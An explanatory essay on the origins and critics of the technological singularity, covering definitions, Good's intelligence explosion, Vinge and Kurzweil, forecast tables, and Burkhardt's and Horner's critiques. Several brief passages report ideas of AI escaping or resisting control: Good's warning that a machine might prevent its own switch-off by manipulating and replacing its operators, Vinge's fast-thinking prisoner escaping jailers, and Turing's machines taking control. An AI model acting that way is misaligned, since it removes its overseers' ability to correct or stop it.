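# The Technological Singularity as the Moment Machine Intelligence Surpasses Human Intelligence: Origins and Critics

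## What does "the moment silicon intelligence surpasses humans" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to foresee. Writers differ on which part of this definition is essential. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction emphasizes the radical transformation of society by innovation, with machines outpacing human intelligence as the main example. For other writers, the essential part is machines surpassing human intelligence, the speed of change, or the impossibility of foreseeing what comes after.

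In *The Trajectory to the "Technological Singularity"*, a short paper on the idea and its problems, Casey Burkhardt (2011) defines the singularity more simply as "the moment at which intelligence embedded in silicon surpasses human intelligence". A few lines later, Burkhardt instead defines it as the point when computer hardware and AI algorithms together "match or exceed the computational ability of the human brain". Burkhardt wrongly treats the two definitions as interchangeable.

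### Two wordings, two tests

The first definition is about what a machine can do, while the second is at least partly about how much it calculates. Burkhardt's remarks on hardware fit this reading of the second definition, since they concern the computations per second and the memory that a machine would need to equal a brain. The second definition also mentions algorithms, so "computational ability" could be read generously to cover everything a brain can work out, which would make the two definitions similar. On the plainer reading, a machine could meet one definition without meeting the other.

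Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that spread the term, has an example of each mismatch. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, sped up enough to go through ten centuries of a dog's experience, would arrive at a single human-like insight. Yet with enough acceleration, it would perform more computation per second than a human brain while understanding nothing that other dogs don't. For the opposite case, Vinge mentions, but calls far-fetched, a human-equivalent mind that runs on hardware weaker than a brain and so thinks slowly. If such a mind reasoned a little better than any human but needed a month for each answer, it would surpass human intelligence with less raw computing power than a brain.

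In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that only gets faster does not become more intelligent. Vinge is less strict and takes fast thinking, which he calls "weak superhumanity", seriously, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers will probably find a way out. Speed can therefore make a mind more capable, provided that the mind is good enough to begin with.

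Matching human intelligence is also different from surpassing it. A machine exactly as capable as a human meets Burkhardt's second definition but not the first. "Human" could also mean several things. Chalmers separates three levels: a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Burkhardt's phrase fits all but the bottom of this range, and the two ends might be decades apart.

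*Human-level AI*, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, in older texts, strong AI, is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not qualify because it could only play chess. A system that could learn an accountant's job one month and a translator's the next, as well as a competent person could, would come close. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains of interest. An example would be a single system that could prove theorems no mathematician could and negotiate better than any diplomat.

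All of this assumes that intelligence is a single thing on which people and machines can be compared. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument depends on this assumption. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, explains why it is shaky. Psychologists mostly reduce human intelligence to a score on IQ tests, which leaves out creative genius and social competence and is of little use for assessing animals, let alone software. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal measure that scores an agent by how well it solves the problems it is likely to face in its environment. But on that measure an agent can be highly intelligent in one environment and dull in another, so a machine might surpass humans in an office but not in a forest.

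It also matters whether the humans may use their tools, because a machine that surpasses an unaided person may not surpass the same person with a computer. One reader of *FAI FAQ draft*, which its author posted online for comment, objected that humans have not designed computers on their own for decades, so a comparison with unaided people is beside the point. Vinge similarly remarked in 1993 that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

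### What the word "singularity" adds

Burkhardt's definition would work just as well for a term like "overtaking point". The word "singularity" brings in ideas from mathematics and physics.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well-behaved, often because its value becomes infinite. For example, if *t* is time in years, 1/(10 − *t*) equals 1 after 9 years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and it is undefined at 10 years. Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date. People who speak of exponential progress heading for a singularity are therefore confusing two kinds of curve.

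Some real forecasts have used formulas that reach infinity at a finite date. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) recalls a famous 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted the population growth of its time, but growth later slowed. A formula usually stops applying where it reaches infinity, so it is little help in predicting what happens there.

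Vinge uses "singularity" in roughly this second, more modest sense. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) describes a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In 1993 he had called the technological singularity a point where our models must be discarded. Chalmers also uses the word in a more moderate sense. He describes a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence both go to infinity within a few years, but notes that the laws of physics rule it out.

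The physical analogy is with black holes. At the centre of a black hole, the equations give matter an infinite density, and this is the singularity itself. Around it lies the event horizon, a boundary that not even light can escape from within, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. Eden thinks the technological term comes from black holes rather than mathematics, and uses the horizon to explain that people before the singularity cannot see what follows it, just as an astronomer cannot see inside a black hole.

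The horizon and the centre of a black hole illustrate different kinds of ignorance, though. As another reader of *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out, physics works at the horizon and predicts what happens to an object that crosses it. Theory breaks down only at or near the centre. In a 1983 magazine piece quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge used the knotted space-time at the centre as his image. That comparison is bolder because it implies that our theories of society would fail, not merely that we would lack a view. The book that did most to make the idea popular was *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil compares the approach to the singularity with the approach to a black hole, which distorts matter and energy on their way to the horizon. In his view, the coming singularity is already changing every institution.

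### Three schools and a formula

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these uses into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up because new technology helps create more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong version holds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and that forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

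Vinge's school, *event horizon*, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology creates something smarter, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is. For example, to know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level.

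*Intelligence explosion* is the view of the statistician I. J. Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Good reasoned that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design a better one, and so on, leaving humans far behind. The core claim is that this feedback loop exists. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence arrives.

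The loop is called *recursive self-improvement* because an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round of improving. For example, suppose a system finds a better way to train AI systems, its developers use the method to train a successor, and the successor finds an even better method. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes such loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays because a round takes only as long as training a new model, while increasing chip production requires building new factories.

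Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims do not. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the observed doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. The strong event-horizon view implies that this is hopeless, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. The strong explosion view implies that the curve is wrong, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace of human engineers. A writer who uses the smooth curve for dates while also predicting a strong explosion therefore contradicts himself.

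This seems right, but few people hold the strong claims without qualification. In 2005, Vinge said only that what lies beyond is "less knowable/predictable than before". That is sensible even in chess, where a weak player can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict who will win. Kurzweil gives AI a large role and also admits problems with prediction. The contradiction undermines careless arguments more than it refutes any one author.

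Unlike Yudkowsky, who divides the accounts, Eden looks for what they share and proposes a formula: singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth, though authors differ on what is growing (intelligence for Good, computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil, economic growth for others). Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which may take hours or decades. Superintelligence is a level of ability at which measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

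Eden claims that the formula covers every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century. It does not cover every use of the word, since Vinge observed that when the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a singularity in the 1950s, he seemed to mean ordinary technical progress, not superhuman intellect. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that they would produce a discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the step would be one more rise in complexity among many.

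Burkhardt's definition fits neither scheme neatly. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists meanings of the term found in the literature, and Burkhardt's is closest to the one that requires only the "emergence of superintelligence". Burkhardt does expect recursive self-improvement and effects that are difficult or impossible to predict, but as consequences of machines surpassing humans, not as part of the definition. Because the definition specifies silicon, it also leaves out enhanced humans, which Eden treats as a separate and very different scenario, and the superhuman intelligence that Vinge allowed could come from brain–computer interfaces or biology.

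Anyone who adopts one of these definitions takes on the following commitments.

| Definition | A date? | A threshold? | A runaway? | Unpredictability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon intelligence surpasses human intelligence | A moment, but no year | Yes: greater ability than humans | No; an expected consequence | No; an expected consequence |
| Hardware and algorithms match or exceed the brain | A point in time, but no year | Yes: equal computational ability | No; an expected consequence | No; an expected consequence |
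| Accelerating change (strong claim) | Yes, forecast from curves | None needed | No; growth stays smooth | No; the curves allow forecasts |
| Event horizon (strong claim) | No | Yes: smarter-than-human minds of any kind | Not required | Yes, total |
| Intelligence explosion (strong claim) | No | Yes: minds able to improve on themselves | Yes | Not required |
| Acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence | Roughly, by mid-century | Yes: superintelligence | Acceleration, from any cause | Yes |

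"Moment" is the least secure part of the phrase. Burkhardt concedes that the singularity is not an instant event that anyone could measure as it happens, and notes that estimates always come as intervals of time, but still calls it an event for convenience. Kurzweil defines it as a future period of very rapid change, though he dates it to around 2045, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours, from a soft one, which takes years and could leave people still disagreeing afterwards about when it began and ended.

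### Three claims in one phrase

"The moment silicon intelligence surpasses humans" tends to carry three claims at once, and each can be true or false without the others.

One assumption in the phrase is that machines can surpass humans at all. Some people deny this because they think silicon cannot support a mind, or because they doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that one thing can have more of than another. Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He argues that if machines produce results that look superintelligent, they will transform the world whether or not they really think.

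Another assumption is that machines will surpass humans at an identifiable moment. This could be wrong even if machines end up far ahead. They surpassed the best human chess player in 1997 and might surpass humans at other work one skill at a time, decades apart, with no single moment when they overtook humans overall.

The last claim is that runaway growth follows. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to come next. An intelligence explosion could also, in principle, begin before silicon intelligence had surpassed human intelligence in Burkhardt's sense. Good's loop requires a machine that is better than humans at designing machines, and such a machine could be worse than most people at nearly everything else.

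## Where did the idea come from?

Predictions of ever-faster progress and of machines taking over from humans are both older than computers. In 1965, I. J. Good connected the two ideas by proposing that machines could design better machines. Vernor Vinge named the result the "singularity" in 1983, and Ray Kurzweil later brought it to a mass audience.

### Before computers

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794) may have been the first to propose the idea. Prasad (2019) argues in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically.

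The model is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a group votes on whether a statement is true, and each member judges independently with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of being right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. If *p* is 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

Prasad reads the theorem as the mechanism behind a virtuous cycle. A society that judges better can teach its children better, which raises *p*, and can improve its medicine and technology, which raises the number of voters. Both changes improve its judgments again. In his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which he wrote while hiding from arrest during the Terror, Condorcet argued that knowledge was already accelerating. He pointed out that someone finishing school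 in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. He also expected the average human life to lengthen forever, and hoped that education might improve the body as well as the mind.

Prasad's claim depends on a very broad definition of an intelligence explosion, which includes any acceleration of knowledge and technology that radically changes humanity. Condorcet's cycle contains no machines. His theorem doesn't describe runaway growth either, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so each additional voter helps less as the group nears certainty. Prasad also has to connect the theorem to the historical argument himself, since Condorcet died in prison before writing the larger work that was to contain his proofs. Condorcet is a plausible ancestor of Kurzweil's belief in accelerating progress, but not of the belief that machines will surpass humans.

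The belief that machines will surpass humans goes back at least to the English writer Samuel Butler, whose *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) is the earliest entry in a timeline in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Butler thought that humans were creating their own successors by steadily giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and would one day find themselves "the inferior race". He recommended destroying every machine. In the passage lukeprog quotes, though, people improve the machines, rather than the machines improving themselves.

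John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), a short story for the magazine *Amazing Stories*, imagined machines that improve themselves. Campbell was 22 and later became an influential science fiction editor. In his story, machines do all the work and most people have become idle. When aliens invade, the machines redesign themselves in a single night, but every human is dead before they drive the invaders off, and the machines inherit the Earth. A scientist in the story explains that a machine can "change far more swiftly than life" (quoted in Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*). Chalmers calls the story perhaps the most notable fictional forerunner of Good's argument.

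### Turing and von Neumann

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, took Butler's prediction seriously. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said humans should then expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

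Turing predicted that machines would take over because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Both are reasons to expect machines to accumulate knowledge faster than people, who must start again with each generation. Neither depends on a machine designing a better machine, so his prediction did not involve an intelligence explosion.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician, a friend of 25 years who had died the year before. In one sentence, Ulam describes a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

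Ulam's account is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought. Ulam quotes von Neumann in the sentence before it but only paraphrases the conversation, so it is unclear which of them chose the word "singularity". Later writers usually place the conversation in the 1950s, although Ulam gives no date. Ulam (1957) also described his first draft as "written in haste" in the letter he sent with it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, though he expected to have time for changes.

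The context doesn't suggest that the two men were discussing intelligent machines. In the sentence Ulam quotes, von Neumann worries that humanity may lose interest in science. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but Ulam doesn't say whether he meant this. Prasad therefore goes too far in reporting that von Neumann claimed progress was approaching a "mathematical singularity". Vinge's reading, that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, fits the text better.

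Von Neumann has a stronger claim to the mechanism behind the singularity than to the word "singularity". In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he discussed automata (self-operating machines) that build other automata. He argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only produce automata simpler than itself. Above that level, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing more complex and more capable ones. lukeprog judges that this comes very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The argument lacks a comparison with human intelligence and any reason to think that the process would be fast.

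### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. He is best known for his 1965 paper, but he had already described the explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end, Good imagines a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that can design an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he writes. He predicts that machines will then solve all the problems of science and nobody will need to work.

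Good believed the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also expected very little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a "critical size". The world would then pass quickly from having no very good machine to having many excellent ones. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

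In the lecture, Good also guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1988. The guess assumed that someone would build such a brain within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He gave two reasons to expect success: electronic components might soon be a million times as fast as neurons, and engineers can choose designs intelligently, while evolution is blind and wasteful. He counted the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion by the estimate he used, as a reason for doubt.

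*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which grew out of talks Good gave in 1962 and 1963, is the first full statement of the idea. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

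Compared with the 1958 lecture, the paper adds a definition and an explicit argument. It also raises the standard from a machine that is good enough at design to one that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. The argument takes up only a small part of the paper. Good spends much more of it on how the brain might store meaning in overlapping groups of neurons, because he thought designers would need to understand the brain, or human thought, better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess how later machines would work, since machines would design them.

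People who quote Good often leave out his proviso that the machine be docile. Chalmers ends the quotation just before it, as does organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. This makes the sentence about the last invention read as a promise that machines will do the rest, although the proviso means that humans may still need to solve the problem of controlling the machine, which Good hopes it will help them do. The omission matters all the more because Good opens the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

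Vinge does quote the proviso, but he thought Good had not followed his own argument far enough. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good became more worried. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, he warned that people might not be able to just switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

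According to Chalmers, few people appreciated Good's 1965 paper at the time. Twenty years later, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added an argument about speed, which Chalmers illustrates with a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The systems then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but the calculation produces a singularity in the mathematical sense, which Good's argument alone does not.

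### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, based his forecasts on the growth of computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected computers to have the power needed for human-level AI before 2010. According to some summaries, he predicted human-level intelligence itself by that date. Prasad reports that he expected robots to exceed human reasoning in roughly 50 years, or around 2038. The dates are compatible if 2010 referred to the hardware and 2038 to the machines' intelligence. In 1998, Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2040 and machines far beyond it by 2050.

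Moravec also differed from Butler in welcoming the successors. He saw intelligent machines as humanity's children. He admitted that they threatened human existence, but thought there was little choice except to build them. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would come sooner or later, and that a larger and more competent culture would be more likely to survive it.

Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught at San Diego State University, introduced the term "singularity" in its current sense in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) follows a few people who missed the disappearance of the rest of humanity, which may have been a singularity. In the afterword, he wrote that a real singularity was unlikely to be such a clean disappearance.

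Vinge's most influential statement of the idea was his 1993 essay, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, interfaces could link people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain directly. Having several routes made Vinge more confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive. He also thought that enhancing humans might be much easier than building AI, since humans already have working minds.

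Vinge acknowledges that the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three. He writes that if neurons turned out to compute far more than most experts believed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were right, the growth in hardware would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Computers would still be very powerful, but no superhuman intelligence would emerge.

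Vinge also explained why he expected the change to be fast. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals. Campbell's story gives a similar explanation, but Vinge was making an argument about the real world. He added that laws could not stop the process, because every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only let someone else make the advance first.

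Vinge based his date mainly on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for claiming over the previous thirty years that success was thirty years away, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept these dates and called the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. But his list of routes now included a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, which he called "Digital Gaia", and no longer listed biology separately.

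He also changed his preferred comparison for the singularity. In 1993, it was the rise of humans among the animals, but in 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a better match. The newer comparison suggests many kinds of mind at once, instead of the single successor to humanity that the earlier one suggests.

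Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeated both dates. Kurzweil's dates for AI also rest on estimates of when engineers will be able to emulate a whole human brain. Chalmers believed that most neuroscientists considered these estimates too optimistic.

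Kurzweil's account differs most from Vinge's in what happens after machines reach the human level. Kurzweil leaves 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, during which people gradually merge with their technology and the curves of technological progress continue upward. Vinge wrote that a month or two, or even a day or two, after the singularity arrives, "we will be in the Post-Human era". Someone living through the change Kurzweil describes could follow it and take part in it. Vinge's essay describes a break after which the old rules no longer apply, though elsewhere he allowed for a slower takeoff.

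### From conferences to philosophy departments

For most of this time, the idea had little support in universities, and most of the discussion took place on internet forums and in popular books. Exceptions included the symposia on superintelligent machines that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

Two organizations then took up the term, though they used it to promote different ideas. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organized an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. In 2009, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, an unaccredited private institute that ran a ten-week graduate programme and shorter courses for executives. It aimed to teach leaders to apply fast-growing technologies to problems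 such as poverty and disease, rather than to study superintelligence.

The Summit also helped bring the idea into academic philosophy. An invitation to speak there in 2009 prompted David Chalmers to write his article, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. Chalmers suspected that academics had avoided the idea because it seemed speculative. He regretted this, because he thought even a small chance of such an event would justify studying it. He restated Good's argument as a list of premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. He was much more cautious about dates than Kurzweil. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

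Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much larger audience. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the book as an attempt to bring analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas", rather than as a deeply original work. Bostrom largely replaced the word "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" because people had used "singularity" in too many senses and it had acquired an almost religious air of technological utopia. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had used both terms for the same chain of events.

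The change of term narrows the claim. "Intelligence explosion" refers to Good's mechanism, so a writer can use it without endorsing Kurzweil's curves or Vinge's view that the future is unknowable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, assumes that people can foresee some of what follows. It lists specific challenges, including new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, and suggests what people can do about them now.

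Heads of AI companies still use the older term, "singularity". Sam Altman of OpenAI titled a June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, and in July 2026 he claimed that the world was now in the singularity. He also denied that there was a single tipping point, which puts his view closer to Kurzweil's gradual ascent than to Vinge's break.

### The predicted dates

The table gives the main forecasts and their status in October 2026. "Open" means only that the deadline has not passed, since it is disputed whether current systems already qualify.

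| Forecaster | What was predicted | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1958 lecture) | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1988 | Missed |
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine, as more probable than not | By the end of the twentieth century | Missed |
| Moravec (1988) | Computing power sufficient for human-level AI | Before 2010 | Disputed, since estimates of the brain's power differ widely |
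| Moravec (1998) | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | 2040, then 2050 | Open |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | The singularity | By 2021 | Missed; he later abandoned the estimate |
| Kurzweil (2005, repeated in 2024) | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005, repeated in 2024) | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

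Every forecast of when the machine itself would arrive has failed if its deadline has passed, unless Altman's claim to the contrary is right. These failures count against the forecasters' methods more than against the idea, because any event that has not happened yet can have only failed or open forecasts. The record does show that Good was overconfident, and he was not extrapolating from a trend. Moravec, Vinge and Yudkowsky all relied on hardware trends, which Chalmers thought a poor guide because he believed the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

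The forecasts also differ in how easily they could be proved wrong. Good claimed only that his machine was more probable than not, so a single miss doesn't prove him wrong. Vinge made a stronger commitment by saying he would be surprised by a date outside his range, but that range covered 25 years. Kurzweil's forecast is the easiest of the open ones to prove wrong, since he has named a year, 2029, and repeated it.

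Casey Burkhardt (2011) and the Finnish computer scientists Matti Pietikäinen and Olli Silvén (2019) summarize this earlier work. Burkhardt wrote 46 years after Good's paper and 18 years after Vinge's essay.

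## What do Burkhardt and Pietikäinen and Silvén say about it?

Burkhardt and Pietikäinen and Silvén all distrust confident forecasts of the singularity, but for different reasons. Burkhardt doubts that forecasters can chart the path to it and takes no position on whether it will happen. Pietikäinen and Silvén think that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. Their evidence supports this for the methods available around 2018, but it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible. Surveys also contradict their statement that most researchers consider human-like general intelligence impossible.

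### Burkhardt's case for modesty

Burkhardt wrote for an audience concerned with the ethics of computing. The piece is on the list of accepted abstracts for ETHICOMP, a conference held at Sheffield Hallam University in England from 14 to 16 September 2011. Because it is an extended abstract, Burkhardt sometimes only announces an analysis, such as a comparison of the main forecasts.

It is hard to say which advances count as progress towards the singularity, because hardware and software must improve in step before machines can overtake people. Kurzweil's published predictions, of which Burkhardt counts 147, are the obvious candidates for milestones. Burkhardt thinks they give some guidance, but that most of them describe side effects of progress rather than steps towards the singularity itself. Kurzweil could therefore be right about nearly all of them and still be wrong about the singularity.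 Good speech recognition, for instance, may show that chips are cheaper and algorithms better, but nobody can tell from that how far machines are from human intelligence.

Burkhardt then divides the obstacles into a hardware problem and a software problem. The hardware has to match or exceed the brain's computing power. Burkhardt mentions the hope that nanotechnology will make this possible, along with the usual appeals to Moore's law. He calls Kurzweil "bold" for suggesting that the law applies to AI as well as to integrated circuits.

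Burkhardt says the software has to model and emulate "every element of the human brain". This requirement is too strict. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without emulating any part of a chess player's brain, and none of the usual definitions of the singularity require emulation. Copying a brain is one possible way to build an intelligent machine, and Kurzweil's forecasts rely on it, but a different design that did the same work would also count.

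Burkhardt reports that Kurzweil expects engineers to solve the software problem within a reasonable time, while Vinge disagrees because software engineering scales badly. (A program ten times as large is usually much more than ten times as hard to get right.) This account makes Vinge sound more sceptical than he was. In 1993 he called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "imminent", and even the latest date he gave was fifteen years before Kurzweil's. His worry about automating complex design work was a caveat to that forecast.

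Burkhardt suggests that the forecasts of Vinge, Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil may differ only because they rest on slightly different assumptions, some of them out of date. Recalculating the forecasts with the best current figures might make them converge or expose a deeper inconsistency.

Burkhardt doesn't do the recalculation, but a simple model shows how it would work. Suppose a machine needs *R* computations per second to equal a brain, today's machines perform *C*, and computing power doubles every *d* years. A machine equal to the brain is then *d* × log₂(*R*/*C*) years away. If computing power has to grow a thousandfold and doubles every 18 months, the wait is about 15 years. A forecaster who thinks the brain is ten times as powerful gets about 20 years. One who accepts the original estimate of the brain but expects computing power to double only every three years gets about 30.

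So Burkhardt is probably right that modest differences in the inputs explain some of the disagreement. Even a tenfold disagreement about the brain moves the date by only five years in this example, while a change in the doubling time changes the length of the whole forecast. But if the recalculated dates agreed, that would be weak evidence for any of them, because forecasters who all measure progress by computing power will all be wrong if computing power is the wrong measure.

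Burkhardt argues that the singularity rests on the assumptions that all human intelligence "is reducible to computing power" and that people will learn enough about the mind to build one in silicon. Burkhardt cites Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who insisted on a distinction between human and machine intelligence, as one of many thinkers who reject this view.

Both assumptions are stronger than necessary. If intelligence were just computing power, there would be no separate software problem, yet Burkhardt has just described one. Believers in machine intelligence need to claim only that some program, on some feasible computer, could do what intelligent people do. They also don't need a complete theory of the mind. Evolution produced human brains without understanding them, and engineers who train a neural network on examples often can't explain how the finished network works.

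Burkhardt closes by quoting Weizenbaum's view that computer professionals have "an enormously important responsibility to be modest" in their claims. Burkhardt warns that otherwise researchers will form unrealistic expectations, which sensational media coverage will spread to everyone else. This conclusion about how experts should behave would hold whether or not the singularity ever came.

Other critics in the same field were much harsher. Horner, in *Googling the Future*, argues that forecasting of Kurzweil's kind is "conceptually and logically flawed" and that better data could not repair it. He objects that Kurzweil writes "will" where he should write "may", ignores the limits on growth, and mistakes a temporary, local trend for a law of history. He also objects on moral grounds that people who believe in such laws stop thinking of technology as something they can choose to shape. He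 calls technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent".

Horner's specific complaints about Kurzweil are reasonable, but the general verdict is too sweeping. Moore's law usefully predicted hardware growth for decades, and Horner's warning that growth will run into limits is also a prediction. Burkhardt's milder position is easier to defend. It also applies to sceptics, since saying that the singularity can't happen is a strong claim about the future too.

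### Pietikäinen and Silvén on superintelligence

Matti Pietikäinen and Olli Silvén are computer scientists at the University of Oulu in Finland, where Pietikäinen is an emeritus professor. Their general introduction to AI came out in Finnish in November 2019. The English edition, *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is dated December 2021 and went online in January 2022.

The English edition contains newer material, so a statement in it may not date from 2019. Judging by its references, Chapter 10, which covers superintelligence, has changed little. Only one dated reference is later than 2018, a 2021 article that the authors cite for Hubert Dreyfus's view that computers can't be intelligent without a body, a childhood and a culture. The chapter doesn't mention GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and is best read as an assessment of AI in about 2018.

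Pietikäinen and Silvén define superintelligence as an "imaginary" agent that transcends the intelligence of the sharpest and most talented people. If it comes at all, they expect it to arise in an intelligence explosion or "similar technological singularity", when the development of intelligence speeds up beyond human understanding. Their definition is less demanding than Bostrom's, since an agent only slightly better than the best people would meet it.

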